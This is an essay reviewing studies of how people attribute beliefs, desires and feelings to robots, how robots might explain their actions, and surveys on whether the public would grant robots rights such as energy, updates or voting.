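De Graaf accepts much of this. The 2022 review points out that people may say a robot lawnmower wants to avoid trees without thinking it has a mind or desires. On this view, people can attribute a mental state to a robot without believing the state is real. That is a slightly odd use of "attribute", since attributing a belief to a friend normally means thinking she has it. It would be clearer to say that the owner talks as if the lawnmower had desires.

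De Graaf and Malle can reply that they claim only that people make *inferences* about a robot's mental states. A viewer who works out that Donald Duck is angry has made an inference too. They can add that spontaneous explanations are better evidence than answers to direct questions, because people asked whether a robot has a mind may give the answer that sounds sensible. This is a good defence of their method, but it means their results are about how people make sense of robots and leave open whether people believe robots have minds.

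### Trying to fool a robot

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by looking at what people predict and do. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, which de Graaf co-authored, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) tested whether people credit robots with *second-order beliefs*, meaning beliefs about someone else's mental state. For example, believing that a person wants to hide a ball from you is a second-order belief, while believing that the ball is under the red cup is a first-order one.

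In the online study, 155 participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. Twice, a person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Participants then predicted whether Pepper could find the ball, and 19% thought it could. The researchers reasoned that these people must have implicitly assumed that Pepper knew what the person was up to.

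Participants then divided up resources in a game against a virtual version of the robot. Thellman and de Graaf report that those who had credited the robot with the second-order belief were less willing to accept its unfair offers. A possible reason is that an unfair offer seems more deliberate, and so more insulting, when it comes from someone who understands other people's intentions.

The result is suggestive, but 19% of 155 is only about 29 people, and they may have had other reasons for their prediction. Some could have thought that Pepper had a sensor that worked while it was looking away, or that it would guess correctly, since there were only two cups. Because participants made their own predictions, those who expected more of Pepper may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how they bargain in general.

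The implicit attributions affected how participants played, but not how they rated the robot's ability to reason about others when asked directly. Seeing Pepper pick the correct cup changed the ratings but not how they played. Thellman and colleagues conclude that implicit and explicit attribution interact in a complex way. A survey that asks people what robots can think or feel may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat one. But behaviour is not conclusive evidence of what people believe either, since the chess player also acts as if the computer wanted to win.

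Thellman and de Graaf worry that people expect too much of robots, because robots arguably cannot reason about other minds. Robots built on language models may be less limited in this way. Wachowiak and colleagues cite tests in which the best models, such as GPT-4, outperformed children aged seven to ten at working out what others believe, although they did worse on second-order questions.

### Should robots explain themselves by beliefs and desires?

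Thellman and de Graaf still defend the 2017 recommendation that a robot should explain its intentional actions by its reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires, and its accidents by causes. The robot would have to tell intentional actions from accidents and pick out the few reasons its listener wants to hear. It would also have to describe objects so that people can identify them, because robots perceive their surroundings differently from humans.

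*Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (2020) provides some evidence that such explanations help. The study based a robot's explanations on the concepts people use to explain each other's behaviour. Every kind of explanation tested made the robot's behaviour more understandable and more desirable. However, stating what the robot was doing worked about as well as giving a reason, and combining the two worked best. The benefit may have come largely from the robot saying something relevant, whether or not it mentioned its reasons.

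Kopecka and Such point out that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they prefer or find most useful. They suggest that a robot could make its explanations less humanlike when people are likely to overestimate its abilities. This would be a reason to depart from de Graaf and Malle's advice in the cases where people most readily attribute a mind to it.

The advice seems better for beliefs than for desires. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) notes that people want explanations mainly after errors or surprises. In those cases, they often need to correct one of the robot's beliefs. If the robot nurse tells the man that it believes he has high blood pressure, he can reply that it has the wrong patient's file. If it tells him that it wants to protect his heart, he learns its goal, but he may also conclude that it cares about him. The robot could avoid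 saying "I believe" too, by telling him "Your file lists high blood pressure", which gives him the same chance to correct the mistake.

### Agency and experience

The kind of mind people attribute to robots matters for moral status. A common account divides perceived minds into two dimensions: *agency*, the capacity to think and act, and *experience*, the capacity to feel and sense. Kopecka and Such note that people tend to grant robots some agency but much less experience. On a properties approach that ties moral status to suffering, a robot would need experience to be a moral patient. Someone who takes this approach could think that the robot nurse plans, remembers and decides, and still see nothing wrong with leaving it in a cupboard.

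Malle questions the number of dimensions in *How many dimensions of mind perception really are there?* (2019). There are good reasons to use more than two. A robot that detects an empty fridge is sensing something, but few people would put this in the same category as feeling cold. Wanting is also hard to place, because it can mean pursuing a goal, as a chess computer does, or longing for something. Kopecka and Such distinguish between thinking, perceiving, desiring, choosing and feeling. Their participants often attributed the first three to robots, but only two of the 1,800 explanations mentioned a choice between alternatives, and only four mentioned a feeling, such as being "fed up of being inside".

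This finding doesn't show that people almost never credit robots with feelings, because the participants were explaining household chores. People rarely mention feelings when they explain why a human housekeeper bought milk or watered a plant, though the study had no human comparison group to measure how rarely. A fairer test would ask people to explain why a robot backed away from someone who had just hit it, and compare their answers with explanations of a person who did the same.

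## Who wants to grant robots rights

With the philosopher Frank Hindriks and the computer scientist Koen Hindriks, De Graaf also ran an online survey that asked people directly whether they expect robots to have feelings and which rights they would grant them. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2021) reports the answers of 200 Americans who took the survey in April 2020. A longer paper with the same title (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) adds 97 people in Europe and 142 from Asia, who took it in May 2021, for a total of 439.

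### Twenty rights, adapted for machines

The researchers collected rights that people, animals and companies already have, or that somebody has proposed for them, and reworded them to suit robots. Most come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two United Nations covenants of 1966. Robots don't eat, so the right to food became a right to energy. The right to health became a right to "updates and maintenance", and the right to education became a right to develop new capabilities. The researchers took a right not to be "terminated indefinitely" from a draft declaration on animal rights, and added "indefinitely" because a robot that loses power can resume where it left off. The right to enter into contracts came from corporate law.

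Respondents rated each right on a seven-point scale, from opposing it to favouring it. One item was "Robots should have the right to… make decisions for themselves." Respondents also rated 21 reasons for granting robots rights in general. For one, they supposed that robots could see, hear, smell and taste, and judged how convincing it would be to grant them rights "when they can perceive the world around them". Other reasons included feeling pain, using language, loving people, looking human and convenience. Finally, respondents rated the mental capacities and humanlike traits they expected future robots to have.

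### Energy and updates, but no vote

The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of rights that people tended to support or oppose together. For example, people who favoured letting robots vote usually also favoured letting them stand for election, so the two answers probably reflect one underlying attitude.

The method sorted 19 of the 20 rights into two groups. The 13 *sociopolitical rights* include voting, owning property, earning fair wages and not being terminated. The other six are energy, updates and maintenance, self-development, processing data, a fair trial and not being abused. The 2021 paper calls this group "computing rights" and the 2022 paper calls it "robot rights", but all 20 are rights for robots, so *functional rights* is a clearer name. The remaining right, the pursuit of happiness, fitted both groups about equally well.

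On average, respondents rated functional rights 5.02 and sociopolitical rights 3.47. The scale's midpoint is 4, so they leaned towards granting the first group and against granting the second. They were confident that robots would be good at interaction, such as moving, talking and learning (5.77). They were undecided about cognition (4.02) and doubted that robots would have feelings (2.67).

Support for functional rights may be weaker than it seems. Someone who agrees that robots should have access to energy may only mean that robots need charging, just as a driver can say a car should have regular oil changes without granting it a right. De Graaf and colleagues concede that respondents may have read these items as operational requirements. They also suggest that people objected to abusing a robot because the abuse would damage somebody's property.

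The right to a fair trial is harder to explain this way, because no owner needs a robot to have one. But the paper reports averages only for groups of rights, so energy and updates could account for most of the 5.02. The right to a fair trial also fits the group less well than the other rights do. When the researchers analysed the Americans alone, it fell between the two groups and they dropped it.

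### Three groups of people

De Graaf and her co-authors used cluster analysis, which groups people who gave similar answers, to sort 437 of their respondents into three clusters based on their ratings of rights and reasons. The table also shows how convincing each cluster found the *compassion reasons*, which are mostly feelings and moral capacities, such as pain, love and a conscience.

| Average rating (1–7) | Cluster 1 (99 people) | Cluster 2 (245 people) | Cluster 3 (93 people) |
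|---|---|---|---|
| Functional rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |
| Compassion reasons | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 |
| Expected cognition | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Expected feelings | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |

People in the first cluster favoured both functional and sociopolitical rights, and people in the third opposed both. The middle cluster, more than half the sample, favoured functional rights but opposed sociopolitical ones. It also had the largest gap between the two ratings, at 1.85 points, compared with 1.48 in the third cluster and 0.90 in the first.

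The paper reports that the three clusters differ significantly in their support for rights, but this was inevitable because the researchers had sorted people by those same answers. The differences in expected capacities are more informative because the researchers did not use those ratings to form the clusters.

The clusters are also less stable than their labels suggest. When the researchers analysed only the Americans, and also sorted them by expected capacities and demographics, they got four clusters. One had only 25 people, who were unusual in expecting robots to have feelings (5.66). It is safer to treat the clusters as a summary of the answers than as distinct types of people.

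The 2022 paper also states that about 80% of people agree that robots should have updates and energy, process data and not be abused. This appears to be the combined share of the first two clusters, whose average ratings were above the midpoint. But an average of 5.19 doesn't mean all 245 people in the middle cluster agreed, so the true share could differ.

### Do beliefs about robots explain the support?

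De Graaf and colleagues next looked for the beliefs that best predicted support within each cluster. For functional rights, the main predictor was expected interaction in the first two clusters and expected cognition in the third. For sociopolitical rights, it was expected cognition in the first and third clusters and expected feelings in the second.

These beliefs, together with a few other ratings, explained 14%, 17% and 25% of the variance in support for functional rights in the three clusters, and 23%, 19% and 41% for sociopolitical rights. These factors therefore did not explain most of the variation within any cluster. The figures are low partly because the study grouped people by their support, which left less variation within each cluster to explain. The pattern is clearer across the three clusters, where support rises with expected cognition and expected feelings.

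The choice of predictors is also somewhat unreliable. The researchers used stepwise regression, which keeps the predictors that best fit the data and so can pick up chance patterns. In the third cluster, for instance, people who expected robots to have more "uniquely human" traits, such as intelligence and morality, were *less* willing to grant sociopolitical rights after controlling for the other predictors. Building a theory on that result would be unwise until it is replicated. Even the reliable results are correlations, and people who like robots may rate them highly on everything.

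De Graaf and her co-authors conclude that the public must first agree on whether robots will ever develop cognitive and affective capacities before there can be a broad consensus on robot rights. The middle cluster's responses support this conclusion. Its members found the compassion reasons fairly convincing but did not expect robots to have feelings, so they might well support more rights if convinced that a robot could suffer.

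The third cluster is a problem for this conclusion. The researchers told people to suppose that robots had the capacity in question when rating the reasons, yet this cluster still rated the compassion reasons at only 2.47. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that the third cluster disagrees with the first about what pain or love would justify, as well as about whether robots will have them, so agreement about capacities would not be enough to change their minds. However, some may have ignored the instruction to suppose something they found absurd, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have interpreted these conditional questions differently.

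### Americans, Europeans and Asians

Americans were overrepresented in the first cluster, Asians in the second and Europeans in the third. The 2022 paper describes Americans as the most optimistic about robots and Europeans as the most sceptical in its discussion, but concludes that there is no strong relation between region and willingness to grant rights. Both can be true because a pattern that is unlikely to be due to chance can still be weak. The reported test result corresponds to a Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, of only about 0.17.

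Even this weak pattern may have little to do with region. The Americans were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The Europeans were recruited there a year later, and the Asians through Prolific, another recruitment platform. Only the Europeans and Asians had to pass an English test. The American sample had more people over 50 and more whose education ended with high school, while the Asian sample was younger and had more university graduates. The researchers call a cultural interpretation premature.

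The choice of recruitment platform alone can change survey results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared 1,510 Americans on Prolific with 1,099 from survey panels that closely matched the national population. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, and demographic differences explained almost none of that gap. The study did not cover Mechanical Turk or anyone outside the United States, so it cannot be used to correct de Graaf's figures. But it shows that where the researchers recruited respondents could explain why the Asian respondents were less enthusiastic than the Americans.

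### Was it the first survey of its kind?

De Graaf's survey was not the first to explore lay opinions on granting robots rights, though her team says in both versions of the paper that, to their knowledge, it was. Lima, Kim and colleagues had already published a survey of 1,270 American internet users in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), which they also called the first of its kind. De Graaf's team had collected its American answers a few months before that paper came out, so the overlap in 2021 is understandable, but the 2022 version repeats the claim. There were also smaller precedents, including a 2018 American study of support for considering robots' rights. De Graaf and her co-authors added breadth by asking the same people about 20 rights, 21 reasons and the capacities they expected robots to have.

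Lima and colleagues asked about 11 rights and found that people leaned against all of them except protection from cruelty. People were most opposed to letting robots and AI programs own assets and to giving them a right to life. The results agree with de Graaf's where the lists overlap, because most of the shared rights are sociopolitical. Lima's list included nothing like a right to energy or updates, so whether the public seems to favour robot rights depends a good deal on which rights a survey includes.

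Lima and colleagues randomly varied how they phrased each right, and people were less willing to support protection from cruelty when the statement called it a right. The researchers infer that people think cruelty towards robots is unacceptable but do not see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it. All of de Graaf's items use the word "right", which may have lowered the support she found for protecting robots from abuse. In Lima's study, people also became more favourable to most of the rights after spending only about a minute and a half on information cards. The most effective cards gave examples of non-humans with legal rights, such as companies and a river in New Zealand, and raised average support by 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

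### Surveys about sentient AI

Later surveys have mostly asked about AI that can feel, whereas de Graaf's rights questions do not describe the robots. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming it existed. About a third thought that at least some such AI should count as a person in law, and about a third would let it bring a lawsuit in some cases. Both figures were lower than those for any of the eight other groups in the survey, which included companies, animals and people not yet born.

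These respondents still wanted the law to protect sentient AI, rating the protection it should have at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, about twice the level they believed it had. They rated the protection animals should have at 73, but only 48% supported calling any animals persons. Support for legal personhood is therefore a poor measure of whether people think a being matters morally.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey puts similar questions to representative samples of Americans every few years. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked which rights an AI should have if the respondent was confident that it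 had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Energy, updates and self-development were among the least popular, supported by 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers.

This is surprising, because the same kinds of rights were popular in de Graaf's survey, and an AI with feelings would seem to have a better claim to them. The samples, scales and wording differ, so the two results may not conflict. But the contrast would make sense if de Graaf's respondents were thinking of maintenance. Guaranteeing energy and self-development to a conscious AI is an open-ended commitment, unlike the chore of charging a household robot. Researchers could test this explanation by asking half of a survey's respondents about a robot that feels nothing and the other half about one that can suffer.

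Opinion may also have changed since late 2024, when Pauketat and her co-authors collected their responses. The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS in 2025.

### Punishing a robot

People may say that nobody should abuse a robot and still treat one badly. In *The Influence of Perceived Gender on Robot Abuse*, a master's thesis at Utrecht, Bagchi (2023) had 64 people punish and reward a robot that appeared either male or female while it solved equations or recognised emotions. Bagchi expected people to punish the female robot more harshly but found no significant difference, although a study of this size could easily miss a small one. People punished both robots less during the emotion task than during the equations. Bagchi and de Graaf published an article on the same subject in 2026.

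Punishing the robot was part of the study, so the thesis provides little evidence about whether people would mistreat one unprompted. The more interesting result is that people treated the robot differently when its job changed. They may have thought it was more sensitive when it was reading emotions, or they may just have been more forgiving of mistakes in a task where the right answer is less obvious. Only the first explanation would be relevant to moral status.

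### From public opinion to moral status

On the properties approach, a survey cannot settle whether robots have moral status. If most people came to believe that fish feel no pain, fish would suffer as much as before. De Graaf's respondents were also in a poor position to judge, since 72% rarely or never encountered a robot. The public has been badly wrong about moral status before, as when it accepted slavery.

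The survey is better evidence of what people think moral status depends on. Respondents found the compassion reasons more convincing (4.62) than reasons such as language, memory and learning (3.73), which suggests that many of them hold something like the properties approach. However, nearly all of the 21 reasons name something a robot can do or feel. Looking human and convenience come closest to being exceptions. None of the reasons describes a robot that a family has lived with for ten years and would miss. Because the survey barely asked about relationships, it could hardly have shown that they matter to people.

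De Graaf and colleagues say their survey fits the social-relational approach because it concerns how people perceive robots. A defender of that approach could reply that the survey measures the wrong thing. In *Should Robots Have Standing?*, an editorial for the collection that includes the survey, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022) contrast relational ethics with the usual practice of first deciding what something is and then how to treat it. A survey about robots' capacities follows the usual practice. On the relational view, the Dutch woman who said that her Karotz "belongs with us" should be a better guide to how robots should be treated than a survey respondent who spends eleven minutes imagining robots in general.

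This is a fair criticism of the survey, but it does not make the social-relational approach right. The approach implies that one Karotz could have moral standing while an identical one next door had none, and that a stray dog nobody cares about could have none either. A defender could reply that moral standing depends on how people *ought* to relate to the dog, but would then need to explain why they ought to treat it kindly, and the obvious explanation is that it can suffer. The editorial acknowledges that the approach is contested, since the collection includes a paper in which Sætra doubts whether it can escape the problems critics have identified.

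Public opinion has a stronger claim to influence the law, although Martínez and Winter note that scholars disagree about how much weight lay judgments should have in law. Companies can sign contracts and own property, though nobody thinks they feel pain. A parliament could likewise pass laws about robots without anyone believing that a robot can be wronged. It could let robots enter into contracts because that was convenient for people, or ban cruelty to robots because, as the legal scholar Kate Darling has proposed, people who are cruel to robots may become crueller to each other.
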